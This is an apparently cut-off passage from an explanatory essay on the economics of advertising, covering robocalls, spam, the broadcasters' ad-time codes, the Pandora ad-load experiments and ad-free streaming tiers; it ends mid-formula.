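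The most direct evidence on small firms today comes from experiments on Facebook and Instagram. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman, Shapiro and colleagues, 2022) studied more than 70,000 advertisers. Meta normally uses data on purchases from advertisers' own sites to find likely buyers. For a random share of users, the researchers had Meta aim the ads at people likely to click instead. The median cost of winning one additional customer rose by about a third, and small advertisers were hurt more than large ones. Two of these researchers had also found the heavy losses on television ads, so they were unlikely to be biased in advertising's favor.

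The experiment measured the value of the data, not of advertising itself. If every advertiser lost the data at once, ad prices might fall, which would reduce their losses. The experiment also can't show where the customers came from. A candle shop that finds a hundred buyers through Instagram may have taken most of them from other candle shops.

### Private returns and social value

An advertiser's return is therefore a poor measure of what its ads are worth to society. In the prisoner's dilemma, an experiment at either firm would show a return of 67%, yet the two firms together gain nothing from the 6 they spend. To detect this, a researcher would have to measure the rival's sales too, or change both firms' advertising at once.

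A negative return can mislead in the other direction, because when a detergent company loses 88 cents on a dollar of advertising, much of that dollar still goes to a television company. Shapiro and colleagues cite an estimate that American consumers would pay $135 billion a year to avoid losing television, about twice the $66 billion that advertisers spent on it in 2019. Subscriptions also fund television, so advertising accounts for only part of that value, but shareholders in detergent companies may be subsidising viewers. Shapiro and colleagues warn that this funding could shrink if advertisers learned how low their returns were.

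Profits also leave out the effect on buyers. If ads force opticians to cut the price of glasses from $33 to $26, each existing customer gains $7 and the opticians lose $7, so the total is unchanged. The social gain comes from people who could not afford glasses before, and from sales moving to opticians who can supply them more cheaply. With cigarettes, profits overstate the social benefit of advertising. An ad that persuades someone to start smoking may be very profitable, but the company's return does not include the harm to the smoker's health.

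## Unwanted calls, texts and email

A television station has a reason to limit its ads, because too many drive viewers away. Nobody has the same reason to limit calls, texts or email. Anyone can contact any number or address for almost nothing, and when people get tired of junk and stop answering, every other caller loses too. Unwanted calls and messages are the clearest example of negative-sum advertising, because even the advertisers can end up worse off.

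### Attention as a shared fishery

In an open fishery, each boat counts its own catch and ignores the fish it takes from other boats, so too many boats go out. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, treat attention in the same way. In their model, many sellers of unrelated products each decide whether to send a person one message. The person reads φ of the n messages that arrive, choosing blindly. Sellers keep joining in until

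(φ / n) × π(n) = γ

where φ/n is the chance that the person reads any given message, π(n) is what the last seller to join earns if the person reads its message, and γ is the cost of sending. Every extra message lowers the chance for all the others. This loss is called *congestion*, and no sender takes it into account.

Suppose 100 sellers can each send a person one message, at a cost of 5 cents. A message that gets read is worth between nothing and 100 cents to its sender, with the values spread evenly across the sellers. The person reads only 20 messages, picked at random. The 80 sellers with the most to gain will send one, because the eightieth has a one-in-four chance of earning 20 cents, which just covers the cost. Now suppose senders must also pay a charge of 15 cents a message.

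| | No charge | Charge of 15 cents |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 80 | 50 |
| Chance of being read | 25% | 40% |
| Sellers keep | $8.00 | $5.00 |
| Charge raises | $0 | $7.50 |
| Total | $8.00 | $12.50 |

The person still reads 20 messages, but those messages are worth more to the sellers, who also save the cost of sending 30 others. After paying the charge, the sellers keep less than before. But if the $7.50 were returned equally to all hundred sellers, none would be worse off than without the charge.

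Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, found that when sending is cheap, a tax on messages benefits every sender if they know enough about who is interested in what. Sellers can gain even if the tax revenue is never returned to them.

Suppose a garden shop and a games shop can each email a gardener and a gamer, who each open one of the emails they receive, chosen at random. An opened email is worth 100 cents to the shop if the reader shares its interest and 20 cents otherwise. If sending an email costs 1 cent, both shops email both people, and each shop earns 50 + 10 − 2 = 58 cents. If a charge raises the cost to 12 cents, emailing the wrong person loses money, because it brings in only 10 cents on average. Each shop then emails only its own enthusiast, who is sure to open it, and earns 88 cents after the charge. The gardener also stops opening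 ads for games.

Sellers may also repeat their messages to get noticed because other sellers are doing the same. Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, show that a higher sending cost can then leave all senders better off, again without a refund, because each message competes with fewer others.

People also decide how much attention to give. In the 2008 model, they judge by the average message, so many poor messages make them read fewer of every kind. If the least profitable messages are also the dullest, a charge for sending removes those first, and people read more. But if the most profitable messages are the least useful, they can drive out the useful ones, and in the extreme case people stop reading altogether. A charge does not help then, because senders would give up the useful messages first.

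A charge would do harm where there is no congestion. If people already read everything they receive and would welcome more, a subsidy would be better under the model. The case for a charge is strongest when the senders are also rivals. Credit card companies sent American households about six billion offers in 2005, and 0.3% got a response. These companies were competing for the same customers as well as the same attention, so one company's spending could offset another's in both contests.

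### Telemarketing and the Do Not Call list

Companies that sold by telephone once had to pay a person to make each call. Automatic diallers and recorded messages removed much of that cost. In 1991 Congress passed the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricted recorded sales calls to homes and automatic calls to mobile phones unless the person had agreed to them. It also allowed the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to set up a national list of people who did not want sales calls. The FCC instead required each company to keep its own list, so people had to ask each company separately to stop calling.

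The national Do Not Call registry opened in 2003. Anyone could add a number for free, and most telemarketers then had to stop calling it, though the rules exempted charities, pollsters and political campaigns. Anderson and de Palma wrote in 2008 that telemarketing had declined dramatically since the registry opened.

They also found that letting people opt out is better than banning the calls, because those who don't opt out want to receive them. But they argue that too many people opt out, because people deciding whether to register don't consider the profit that sellers lose. This is right only if a seller's profit is a gain to society. If a caller is stealing from people, the profit is the victims' loss, so no gain to society offsets the annoyance.

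The registry also offers some evidence of how much unwanted calls bothered people. Before 2003, several states ran similar lists for a small fee, and most people did not pay it, according to figures that Anderson and de Palma cite. A great many then signed up for the free national list. Many people may have disliked the calls, but not enough to spend a few dollars, although some may not have known about the state lists or may have doubted that they would work.

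An alternative is to let people set their own price for receiving a call. A student might accept a cent, while a busy economist might want ten dollars. Anderson and de Palma think this would be better for people who would otherwise opt out of all calls. But people who would not have opted out might set their price too high, as any monopolist would, and turn away calls worth having.

### Cheap calls and false numbers

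A do-not-call list stops only callers who obey the law. Internet calling made it cheap to phone millions of Americans from anywhere in the world, and easy to "spoof" a call by displaying a false number. As lawful telemarketers stopped calling, the remaining callers were more likely to be dishonest, so people had more reason not to answer.

A member of Congress said at a House hearing that the TRACED Act of 2019 raised the penalties and promoted a caller authentication system called STIR/SHAKEN (U.S. Congress, 2025). The phone company where a call starts vouches for the number with a digital signature, which the company delivering the call checks. This can show that a number is genuine, but scammers can also use genuine numbers.

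Fewer than half of the 9,242 phone companies that had filed with the FCC by September 2025 had fully installed robocall-fighting software, according to CBS News' *Americans are getting 2.5 billion robocalls a month*. Large carriers have done much better than small ones, for which the costs are a greater burden, according to an industry executive in GSMA's *TNS 2026 Robocall Report*.

Spoofing has become harder, so scammers now try to get real numbers, and a group of state attorneys general wants the FCC to restrict access to them, according to the City of Rochester's *Attorney General Formella pushes federal government to further crackdown on illegal robocalls* (2026). On 19 November 2026 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from getting American numbers directly, as reported by Phillips (2026), in *Fed up with robocalls?*

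### How many calls, and how many are fraud

Americans received 52.5 billion robocalls in 2025, or about 4.4 billion a month, according to a count by the call-blocking company YouMail, cited by the Joint Economic Committee (2026). YouMail's *U.S. Consumers Received Just Over 4.25 Billion Robocalls in June* (2026) reports a slightly lower figure for June 2026, 4.25 billion, which is roughly a dozen calls for every person in the country.

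Many robocalls are useful. ConsumerAffairs' *Robocalls fell sharply in January, but billions still reached U.S. consumers* reports that January's robocalls included 1.10 billion notifications, as well as payment reminders. Telemarketing and scams made up about 60% of robocalls in April 2026, according to Telecompetitor.

The consumer group PIRG counts only telemarketing and scam calls. By its count, these rose from 2.14 billion a month in 2024 to 2.56 billion a month in the first nine months of 2025, which *Ringing in Your Fears 2025* (Murray, Tracy and Mela, 2025) calls a six-year high. They seem to have fallen since. WJR's *Despite Crackdown, Robocalls Remain Consistent* (2026) reported in October that unwanted calls were declining.

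Separating marketing from fraud is harder. New Hampshire's attorney general said that Americans received 29.6 billion "scam robocalls and texts" in 2025. That is close to PIRG's rate for scams and telemarketing combined, so it probably includes many calls selling real products. Nomorobo's *Annual report 2025* (2026) gives a much lower share for fraud. The company estimates that 13 million of the 86 million robocalls it blocked, about 15%, were attempts to steal money. More than half of the texts it blocked were scams. These figures cover one company's customers and depend on how it classifies calls. Some of the other 85% of blocked calls may also have been illegal, since a recorded sales call can be illegal even when the product is genuine.

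Fraud does far more damage per call than other unwanted calls do. The median loss reported to the Federal Trade Commission in 2025 was $1,835 for scams that began with a phone call and $1,000 for those that began with a text, according to the Joint Economic Committee.

Most people have responded by not answering. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered their mobile phone when an unknown number called. Another 67% let it ring but checked for a voicemail, and 14% ignored the call. This also affects callers with nothing to sell, such as a hospital ringing from a number the patient doesn't recognise. Alex Algard, who runs Hiya, a company that sells call protection, told Telecompetitor that people are "missing the ones that matter", which is consistent with the Pew figures.

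### What email spam costs

The best-known estimate of the damage is for email. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimates that spam costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the worldwide revenue of spammers and the merchants they advertise, which it puts at about $200 million.

The cost of spam consists of users' time and spending on technology, as Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012) explains. Rao and Reiley estimated the cost of users' time by multiplying the number of spam emails that get past filters by the cost of dealing with each. To estimate spammers' revenue, they relied on computer scientists who had infiltrated spammers' operations. In a well-known 2008 study of this kind, researchers took over part of a network of hijacked computers, tracked about 350 million emails advertising a pharmacy, and found that only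 28 recipients tried to buy anything.

Time is hard to price, so the $20 billion is uncertain, but even a tenth of that would be ten times the revenue. The comparison also understates how far the costs exceed spammers' gains, because it sets costs in one country against worldwide revenue, and revenue is more than profit. It leaves out any benefit to customers who got the pills they wanted, but that benefit would have to be enormous to change the result.

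Bill Gates once suggested charging a penny or less to send an email. At a penny each, the 350 million pharmacy emails, which led to 28 attempted purchases, would have cost $3.5 million to send. But nobody owns email, so nobody could have collected the postage. Spammers also send much of their mail from other people's computers, so the bill might have gone to the owners of those computers.

### Filters and AI callers

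Filters have stopped much of the unwanted email that charging senders would have deterred. Google says that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam. Since 2024 Google and Yahoo have also set conditions for sending bulk email to their users, much as an owner of the inbox might. Senders must prove who they are, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep complaints low.

Anderson and de Palma expected that an owner who charged senders would end congestion, because it would earn more from a few messages that people are sure to read than from many that they might not. The owner might still set the price too high, or let in too many messages because it ignores how annoying they are. Filters throw away some mail that people want. Even after sorting, the messages that pass a first glance still compete with each other for attention, and in the model a small charge still helps.

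AI removes the remaining cost that limited unwanted phone calls, because software can now hold a conversation that used to need a paid caller. At the U.S. Congress hearing in June 2025, a member described "a lot of" AI-generated calls and texts, including cloned voices. The FCC had ruled in 2024 that AI voices count as artificial voices under the 1991 law, so callers generally need consent to use them. Fraudsters who already ignore the registry are unlikely to seek that consent. AI also makes screening easier, and some phones can now answer an unknown caller and ask what the call is about before they ring.

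### Who pays for the network

Telemarketing shows how competition for attention can hurt everyone involved. Unlike broadcast advertising, however, it does not fund what its audience receives, because subscribers pay for the phone network through their bills and supply the conversations themselves.

Bulk mail is in between, because the senders pay postage, which helps fund deliveries. In 2006 the US Postal Service raised its lowest bulk rate from 8.8 to 13.1 cents. Anderson and de Palma report that 46% of bulk mail goes unopened. They think higher rates could even bring in more money, since people would open more of their mail if they expected it to be better.

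## Advertising time on radio, television, cable and streaming

The number of ad minutes per hour gives a rough idea of how far the risk of losing their audience has restrained broadcasters.

The figures vary with what people count. Some cover only commercials, while others cover all "non-programme" time, or clutter, which also includes public service announcements and trailers for the network's other shows. In November 1998 ABC's prime-time shows carried 16 minutes 27 seconds of clutter an hour, of which 10 minutes 19 seconds was commercials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prime-Time TV 'Clutter' at All-Time High* (1999).

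### Radio

Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, told a radio conference in February 1922 that it was inconceivable to let such a useful service be "drowned in advertising chatter". Six months later, the New York station WEAF charged a property company $50 to talk about its apartments on air. WEAF belonged to the telephone company AT&T, which saw it as a sort of public phone booth where anyone could pay to address the city.

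Sponsors soon began to pay for whole programmes and put their names on them, as a battery maker did with *The Eveready Hour*. Ad minutes are therefore a poor measure of advertising on early radio, because a concert named after a battery brand is partly an ad throughout, even if it contains very little selling.

In 1929 the stations' trade group, the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB), adopted a code that banned commercials between 7 and 11 in the evening, when families were listening. Stations largely ignored it, according to MacCarthy's *Broadcast Self-Regulation* (1995). Fewer than half belonged to the NAB, and even members did not have to comply. A 1939 code limited advertising by time of day and length of programme, and this time the NAB set up a committee to enforce it. MacCarthy thinks the industry acted partly because it feared the FCC would step in. By 1945 the NAB had reduced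 the code to a guide.

The later radio limit was 18 minutes of commercials an hour. In 1981 the FCC stopped restricting commercial time on radio.

Clear Channel, then the biggest American radio station owner, voluntarily cut its commercial time by roughly a fifth from the start of 2005, under the slogan "Less Is More". It hoped that listeners would stay longer and that advertisers would pay more for each spot, but its radio revenue fell that year.

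### Television under the broadcasters' code

Television had a voluntary code from 1952. NAB's *The Television Code* (1975) set these limits on non-programme minutes per hour:

| | Prime time | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| Stations affiliated with a network | 9:30 | 16:00 |
| Independent stations | 14:00 | 16:00 |
| Children's programmes, weekends | – | 10:00, falling to 9:30 in 1976 |
| Children's programmes, weekdays | – | 14:00, falling to 12:00 in 1976 |

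The limits for network affiliates covered commercials and trailers for other programmes, but not public service announcements. The code also allowed no more than four interruptions in most hour-long prime-time shows. By the time of the antitrust case, affiliates could show nine and a half minutes of commercials in a prime-time hour, plus half a minute of trailers.

A station that broke the rules could lose the right to display the NAB's "Seal of Good Practice". Although that penalty seems mild, over 65% of commercial stations subscribed to the rules in 1978, and they accounted for an estimated 85% of viewing, according to Greene (1982), the judge in the antitrust case *United States v. National Association of Broadcasters*.

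The FCC supported the code. In 1963 it proposed to make the code's time limits binding on every station, but dropped the proposal after broadcasters objected and the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop it. MacCarthy reports that the FCC still used the limits for a time as a guideline for renewing licences, so a station that ran far more ads than they allowed risked closer review. In 1974 the FCC declined to limit ads in children's programmes because the NAB had already agreed to do so.

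### The antitrust case and what followed

In June 1979 the Justice Department sued the National Association of Broadcasters (NAB). The department's argument, which did not address viewers' irritation with ads, was that stations which jointly limited their ad minutes were restricting supply and so raising the price advertisers paid.

The case is odd given Anderson and Coate's model, in which rival stations cut ads to win each other's viewers and a cartel would run more ads. The government's theory makes sense if stations competed mainly for advertisers, who could buy time on any of them.

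In March 1982 Greene struck down only a rule against advertising two unrelated products in a commercial shorter than a minute, because it forced some companies to buy more airtime than they wanted. He left the legality of the time limits for a trial, where the government would have had to show that the code, rather than some other constraint, was limiting supply and affecting prices.

The trial never took place. The NAB agreed to drop the disputed rules and adopt no new ones on the quantity, length or placement of ads, according to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1982). Individual stations could still set their own limits. The court entered its *Final Judgment* (1982) on 23 November.

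Little changed at first. The three big networks said the decree would have no immediate effect and that any change would probably come from independent stations (The Press, *U.S. removes restriction on adverts*, 1982). In January 1983, broadcasters' representatives said most stations were still following the code (The Christian Science Monitor, *Commercials unlimited*).

In 1984, the FCC deregulated commercial television. It argued that viewers and advertisers would both abandon a station that ran too many commercials, and pointed to a fall in complaints (Wicks, 1989, *The Effect of Market Structure, Profitability and Organization Size on Commercialization, Clutter*). Advertisers disagreed and predicted more clutter.

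Two advertisers' trade groups monitored prime-time network television for two weeks in 1998 and found an average of 15 minutes and 44 seconds of clutter an hour, a record. A few years later the research firm PhaseOne put the figure at about 17 minutes, up 36% in a decade, according to Next TV's *Ad Clutter Keeps Climbing*. That implies about twelve and a half minutes in the early 1990s.

Much of the increase was not paid advertising. *A Two-Sided, Empirical Model of Television Advertising and Viewing Markets* (Wilbur, 2008) gives a breakdown, in half-hour averages, from the trade groups' survey of one week in November 2001. The last column below doubles those averages to give hourly figures.

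| Minutes per hour | Code limit for affiliates in prime time, 1982 | Network average, 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| Commercials, national and local | 9:30 | 12:32 |
| Trailers for other programmes | 0:30 | 4:06 |
| All non-programme time | 10:00 | 16:44 |

Trailers account for slightly more than half the difference. The comparison is rough, because one column is a limit and the other an average, and stations also used some of their local time for promotion. Measured from ten minutes an hour, non-programme time rose by about two-thirds after 1982. Wilbur writes that it more than doubled, but he starts from a limit of three ad minutes per half hour, which is lower than the code's.

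The end of the code removed one restraint, but it is unclear how much of the increase this caused. The networks did not rush to add commercials, and the FCC dropped its own guideline less than two years later. The networks were also losing viewers to cable. Television executives told the Los Angeles Times that they had to sell more time to give advertisers the same reach as before. They also had to pay for and promote costlier programmes. David Poltrack of CBS said of its airtime that "obviously you want to sell as much of it as you can".

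By contrast, Congress passed a law in 1990 that limits ads on children's television to 10.5 minutes an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays, as set out in govinfo's *Title 47—Telecommunications*. The weekend limit is only a minute above the old voluntary one.

### Cable

Cable television carried ads from the start. The first American cable systems, in the late 1940s, brought ordinary broadcast stations, including their commercials, to towns with poor reception, and subscribers paid for a clearer picture. Many people believe that cable began without ads and that greed later spoiled it, but this is true only of some channels.

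HBO, which began in 1972, charged extra for films without commercials, and it has probably shaped how people remember the period. But ESPN, CNN and MTV, which launched between 1979 and 1981, all sold advertising from the start. Some channels do fit the popular story that cable began without commercials and added them later. Nickelodeon opened in 1979 without commercials and added them in the mid-1980s, and the film channel AMC began interrupting its films in the early 2000s.

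Cable channels eventually showed more ads than the broadcast networks did, even though cable viewers were also paying a subscription. The ratings company Nielsen counted commercial minutes per hour:

| | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast networks | 13:25 | 14:15 |
| Cable channels | 14:27 | 15:38 |

This seems to contradict the models, in which a station that charges viewers cuts its ads because it can charge more for a service with fewer of them. The likely explanation is that cable channels were sold in bundles. A subscriber paid one bill for dozens of channels, and each channel received a fee for every household that got it, whether or not anyone there watched. A channel that halved its ads could not charge its viewers more for the improvement. It could only try to negotiate a better deal when its contract with the cable company came up for renewal.

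Some channels made room for more commercials by cutting opening titles, squeezing the credits and running old shows slightly too fast. In 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that TBS, TNT and TV Land were doing this. A viewer compared a *Seinfeld* repeat on TBS with an earlier broadcast and estimated that the repeat ran about 7.5% faster. At that speed a 22-minute episode ends a minute and a half early, which leaves room for three more 30-second commercials. This is a clear case of advertising making a programme worse, because the same episode had already aired at its proper speed.

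Falling audiences made this worse. Channels promise advertisers a certain number of viewers, so if fewer people watch, the channels have to run more ads to make up the total. The extra ads may then drive away more viewers.

Some owners tried to reverse the trend. Turner cut commercial time by about half in original shows on its channel truTV in 2016. In 2018 Fox said it wanted to cut ads to two minutes an hour by 2020, but it fell far short. An owner who cuts ads loses revenue immediately, while viewers may take months to notice, if they notice at all.

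### Limits in other countries

Governments elsewhere did not leave the matter to broadcasters. Anderson compared the rules as they stood in 2005:

| Maximum ad minutes | Average per hour | Any single hour |
|---|---|---|
| United States, except children's programmes | none | none |
| Australia, evenings (includes trailers) | 13 | 15 |
| European Union rules | 9 | 12 |
| British commercial channels | 9 (7.5 in prime time) | 12 |
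| France, broadcast channels | 6 | 12 |
| Sweden, commercial channels | 6 | 8 (10 in the evening) |
| Dutch public channels | about 4 | 12 |
| BBC and Swedish public channels | 0 | 0 |

An American watching network television in 2001 saw about five more minutes of commercials an hour than the average allowed in British prime time. The BBC showed no commercials, but a British household with a television had to pay a licence fee, which was £126.50 a year in 2005, even if it never watched the BBC.

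These differences show that heavy ad loads are not inevitable, but not whether the limits made viewers better off, because the countries also differed in how much public money they spent on programmes. Limiting ads can also be expensive. France banned evening ads on its main public channels in 2009 and planned to extend the ban to the whole day, but delayed the extension when advertising income had dropped and the government had not found enough money to replace it.

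European limits have also become looser. Since 2018, EU rules have allowed ads to fill up to 20% of the time in each of two periods, 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. and 6 p.m. to midnight. That averages 12 minutes an hour, but a channel can show more than 12 minutes of ads in its most popular hour.

### How viewers respond to more ads

Wilbur made the first attempt to measure how a programme's total ad time affects its audience. He combined ratings from the 50 largest American television markets with the amount of national advertising on six networks, for weekday evenings over four weeks in 2003. His model predicts that if a highly rated network cut its ad time by 10% and its rivals did not react, its audience would typically grow by about 25%.

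This is a surprisingly large effect, and Wilbur's other results make it harder to believe. He estimates that a 10% increase in the price of ads reduces the quantity that advertisers buy by 29%. A network that sold 10% less time could therefore charge about 3% more per viewer. With 25% more viewers, its revenue would rise by about 16%. If the estimate is right, networks were giving up a lot of revenue every evening. They may have expected rivals to match any cut, or may not have known how viewers would respond, but the estimate could also be too high.

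Wilbur, Goeree and Ridder (2008) later studied more than 10,000 hours of network programming from 2004 to 2007 and found that 10% more ad time typically reduced the audience by 15%. This effect is smaller than the earlier estimate, but it still implies that networks were running more ads than was good for their profits.

Wilbur also compared what networks showed with what viewers and advertisers preferred. Action and news, which viewers liked best, made up 16% of network hours, while comedy and reality shows, which advertisers preferred, made up 47%. This fits the argument that ad funding shifts programmes towards advertisers' tastes, but reality shows are also cheap to make, so a network funded entirely by viewers might have favoured them too.

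### The Pandora experiment

The best evidence comes from internet radio, where a company can give different people different numbers of ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, report an experiment on almost 35 million listeners to Pandora, an American music service. It ran from June 2014 to April 2016. (Huang, Reiley and Riabov wrote the first version of the study in 2018.)

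Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine ad schedules, with three, four or six breaks an hour and an average of one, one and a half or two ads in each break. A larger control group kept the normal schedule. Each listener stayed on one schedule for all 21 months. Pandora could not find an advertiser for every slot, so the number of ads differed less between schedules than planned. The lightest schedule averaged 2.7 ads an hour, the normal one 3.6 and the heaviest 5.0.

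By the final month, listeners on the heaviest ad schedule were spending 2.9% less time on Pandora than the control group, and those on the lightest were spending 1.8% more. Across the groups, each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. It made little difference whether the ads came in many short breaks or a few long ones.

The effect took more than a year to develop fully, and an experiment of a month or two would have found only a third of it. A company that tests a heavier ad load for a few weeks could easily conclude that it has little effect on listening. Most of the decline came from people listening on fewer days or giving up Pandora altogether, and only about 18% came from shorter listening on the days when they did tune in.

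Even the full effect was small compared with the increase in ads. One extra ad an hour raised the normal load by about 28%, so if listening fell by 2.1%, Pandora could still play about 25% more ads in total. The risk of losing listeners would have done little to limit the number of ads, unless the extra slots were hard to sell or lowered the price of the others. Under their agreement with Pandora, the researchers could not discuss what the company should do.

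A 10% increase in ads reduced listening on Pandora by 0.7% in the long run, whereas Wilbur found that a 10% cut in television ads raised the audience by 25%. The difference may be partly because television viewers can easily change channels and because Pandora's normal ad load was light, at under two minutes an hour if each ad lasted 30 seconds. But the method probably matters too. When Goli and colleagues ignored the random assignment and applied standard statistical methods to the control group, they got effects on listening time between 1.7 and 5.5 times as large as the true one. One reason is that advertisers limit how often the same person hears an ad. People who listen all day run out of ads, which lowers their ad load, and in the data it looks as if the lighter ad load made them listen more.

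The experiment changed ads only in the mobile app, which accounted for about 80% of listening, so the true effect could be somewhat larger. It also changed ads on only one service. If all music services had added ads together, listeners would have had fewer alternatives and might have tolerated more ads.

Some listeners responded to extra ads by paying for Pandora's ad-free version, which cost $4.99 a month. Each additional ad per hour raised the share of listeners who subscribed by 0.14 percentage points and the share who stopped listening altogether by 0.34 points, so more than two people left for each one who started to pay. Listeners over 55 were about twice as likely as those under 25 to respond by subscribing, while younger people were more likely to leave.

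### Why an ad-free plan can make the cheap plan worse

An *ad-free tier* is a version of a service that costs more and shows no ads. It sorts customers by how much ads bother them compared with how much they mind paying. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2023), in *Personalized Versioning*, describe the choice with a simple formula. A customer gets

- θ − αz from the version with ads, and
- θ − βp from the paid version,

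where θ is the value of the service, z the ad load, p the price, α how much the customer dislikes each ad and β how much the customer dislikes paying each dollar. Leaving out random variation in tastes, people pay when αz is greater than βp. The seller can therefore win subscribers by lowering the price or by adding ads to the other version.

Suppose a video service has two customers, one busy and one patient, who would each value it at $16 a month without ads. Each minute of ads per hour lowers that value by $2 for the busy viewer and 50 cents for the patient one. Advertisers pay $1 a month per viewer for each of the first four minutes and nothing for additional minutes. If the service has no ad-free plan, it has no reason to show more than four minutes of ads an hour.

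Now the service adds an ad-free plan. The busy viewer would pay up to $8 to avoid four minutes of ads, so that is the most the service can charge for the plan. If it doubles the ads to eight minutes, it can charge $16.

| Per month | No ad-free plan, 4 minutes | Ad-free plan at $8, 4 minutes | Ad-free plan at $16, 8 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy viewer keeps | $8 | $8 | $0 |
| Patient viewer keeps | $14 | $14 | $12 |
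| Service earns | $8 | $12 | $20 |
| Total | $30 | $34 | $32 |

The ad-free plan does no harm if the ad load stays the same. It saves the busy viewer $8 of annoyance and costs the service only $4 in ad revenue. But the service earns most by adding four more minutes of ads that no advertiser pays for, purely to make the free version more annoying. Both viewers are then worse off than they would be without the ad-free plan.

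Economists use the term *damaged good* for a product that the seller has deliberately made worse. IBM once sold a cheaper laser printer that was the same as its faster model except for a component that slowed it down. Goli and colleagues cite a 2009 paper by Tåg, who found that introducing an ad-free subscription makes consumers worse off, because the seller then has a reason to make the free version worse by adding ads.

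A seller may also add ads without intending to make the ad-supported plan worse. Once the people who hate ads most have moved to the paid plan, those who remain are more tolerant, so each extra ad drives away fewer of them. Similarly, in Wilbur's simulation of ad-skipping technology, networks run more ads when some viewers can avoid them.

Competition can stop this. Suppose there are three patient viewers for every busy one, and a rival would take all the patient ones if the service showed more than five minutes of ads. The service would earn $22 at five minutes, with $10 from the subscriber and $12 from ads, but only $16 at eight, so it would stop at five.

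Personalizing the number of ads can also harm listeners. A second Pandora experiment, on more than seven million users, tested what would happen if the company gave more ads to the people most likely to respond by subscribing and fewer to others. The published version, *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, estimates that this would raise subscription profits by 7% without reducing advertising profits. Without personalization, Pandora would have to give everyone 22% more ads to get as many subscribers. Personalization would leave listeners about 2% worse off on average, and those most willing to pay would lose the most.

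### Streaming

Like cable, streaming was never entirely free of ads. Hulu carried them from its launch in 2008. But Netflix had built its business on subscriptions alone, and many people signed up partly to avoid commercials. Netflix introduced a cheaper plan with ads in November 2022, after losing subscribers earlier that year. Disney+ followed in December. In January 2024 Amazon put ads into Prime Video for existing American customers and charged $2.99 a month to remove them.

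These were the monthly prices in the United States:

| | Late 2022, with ads | Late 2022, without | Late 2025, with ads | Late 2025, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix (Standard) | $6.99 | $15.49 | $7.99 | $17.99 |
| Disney+ | $7.99 | $10.99 | $11.99 | $18.99 |

The extra cost of an ad-free plan rose from $8.50 to $10 at Netflix and from $3 to $7 at Disney+. In 2023 Netflix stopped offering new American customers its cheapest ad-free plan, which had cost $9.99.

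Many people have chosen streaming plans with ads. Netflix said in early 2025 that its ad plan accounted for more than half of new sign-ups in the countries that had it. In November 2025 it claimed 190 million monthly viewers for the plan. It reached that figure by estimating the number of people in each household, so the number of accounts is much smaller. In January 2026 the company said it had earned over $1.5 billion from advertising in 2025 and expected that to roughly double in 2026.

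These choices give a rough idea of the nuisance cost of ads. Suppose someone watches Netflix for 30 hours a month with five minutes of ads an hour. The ad-free plan would remove 150 minutes of ads for an extra $10, or just under seven cents a minute. People who could easily afford the $10 and still choose the ads presumably mind them less than that. For people who are short of money, the choice reflects their budget more than how much they mind the ads.

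Streaming services show much less advertising per hour than traditional television. Netflix promised an average of four to five minutes an hour when it launched its ad-supported plan. Amazon began with about two to three and a half minutes, but Adweek reported that by June 2025 it was offering ad buyers four to six. Six minutes is well under half of what Nielsen counted per hour on cable in 2013.

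So a household that swapped cable for streaming with ads now sees far fewer commercials per hour. This happened because viewers left for a competitor, much as Doctorow would recommend, not because cable channels cut their ads. Within streaming, however, ad time has risen. A Prime Video customer who did nothing went from no ads to perhaps five minutes an hour in about a year and a half.

Amazon's increase fits the theory of damaged goods, but a new advertising business would also show more ads as it found more buyers. To tell the two explanations apart, you would need to know whether the extra minutes were profitable on their own or only because they pushed people towards the ad-free plan. The companies have those figures but do not publish them.

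Disney+ subscribers have the strongest complaint. Until December 2022 they paid $7.99 a month and saw no ads, and three years later the version with ads cost $11.99. But the earlier price was not going to last, because Disney's streaming business lost about $4 billion in its 2022 financial year and shareholders were paying for part of what subscribers watched.

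## Crowded web pages and paid search results

A television hour has room for only so many commercials, but a web publisher can always add another ad to a page or spread an article over ten pages so that each click loads new ads. Advertisers usually pay these sites for each view, so a click on a misleading headline earns as much as a click on an accurate one. Search companies mostly earn money when someone clicks an ad, and they are tempted to make ads look like ordinary results because people click more ads when they can't tell the difference.

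### What annoying ads cost a site

An irritating ad is worth running only if it earns more than the site loses when readers leave, but few sites know how much they lose. Goldstein, McAfee and Suri (2013) measured this loss in *The Cost of Annoying Ads* by paying people to sort emails.

First, 141 people rated web ads, some animated and some frozen on the last frame. The 21 most annoying ads were all animated, and the 24 least annoying were all still. Then 1,223 people sorted emails for 0.2 to 0.6 cents per email and could stop whenever they liked. Beside each email, some saw two of the ten most annoying ads, some saw two of the ten least annoying, and some saw no ads.

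People who saw no ads sorted 25% more emails than people who saw annoying ads, and people who saw inoffensive ads sorted 19% more. Because pay also varied at random, the researchers could work out how much extra pay would have led people with annoying ads to sort as many emails as the others. It was $1.53 per thousand pages to match people with no ads, and $1.15 to match people with inoffensive ads. The annoying ads also made people slightly worse at sorting.

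In *The Dollar Cost of Annoying Display Ads*, Goldstein told Microsoft that the team would have lost money by running the bad ads at market rates. The result depends on the rate, and a site with two ads on each page would break even if each ad paid about 77 cents per thousand views. Someone with ten years of messages in an email account will also put up with more annoyance than people doing piecework, who can switch to another task in seconds.

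Goldstein suggests that sites run money-losing ads because their sales staff want to sell as many ads as possible now, while the loss of readers comes later and is harder to see.

The paper also has a model in which a site gets worse deliberately. Readers move towards a site that offers them more than its rivals do, but they take time to react. The site's long-run share of readers is

1 − (r / λ) × k

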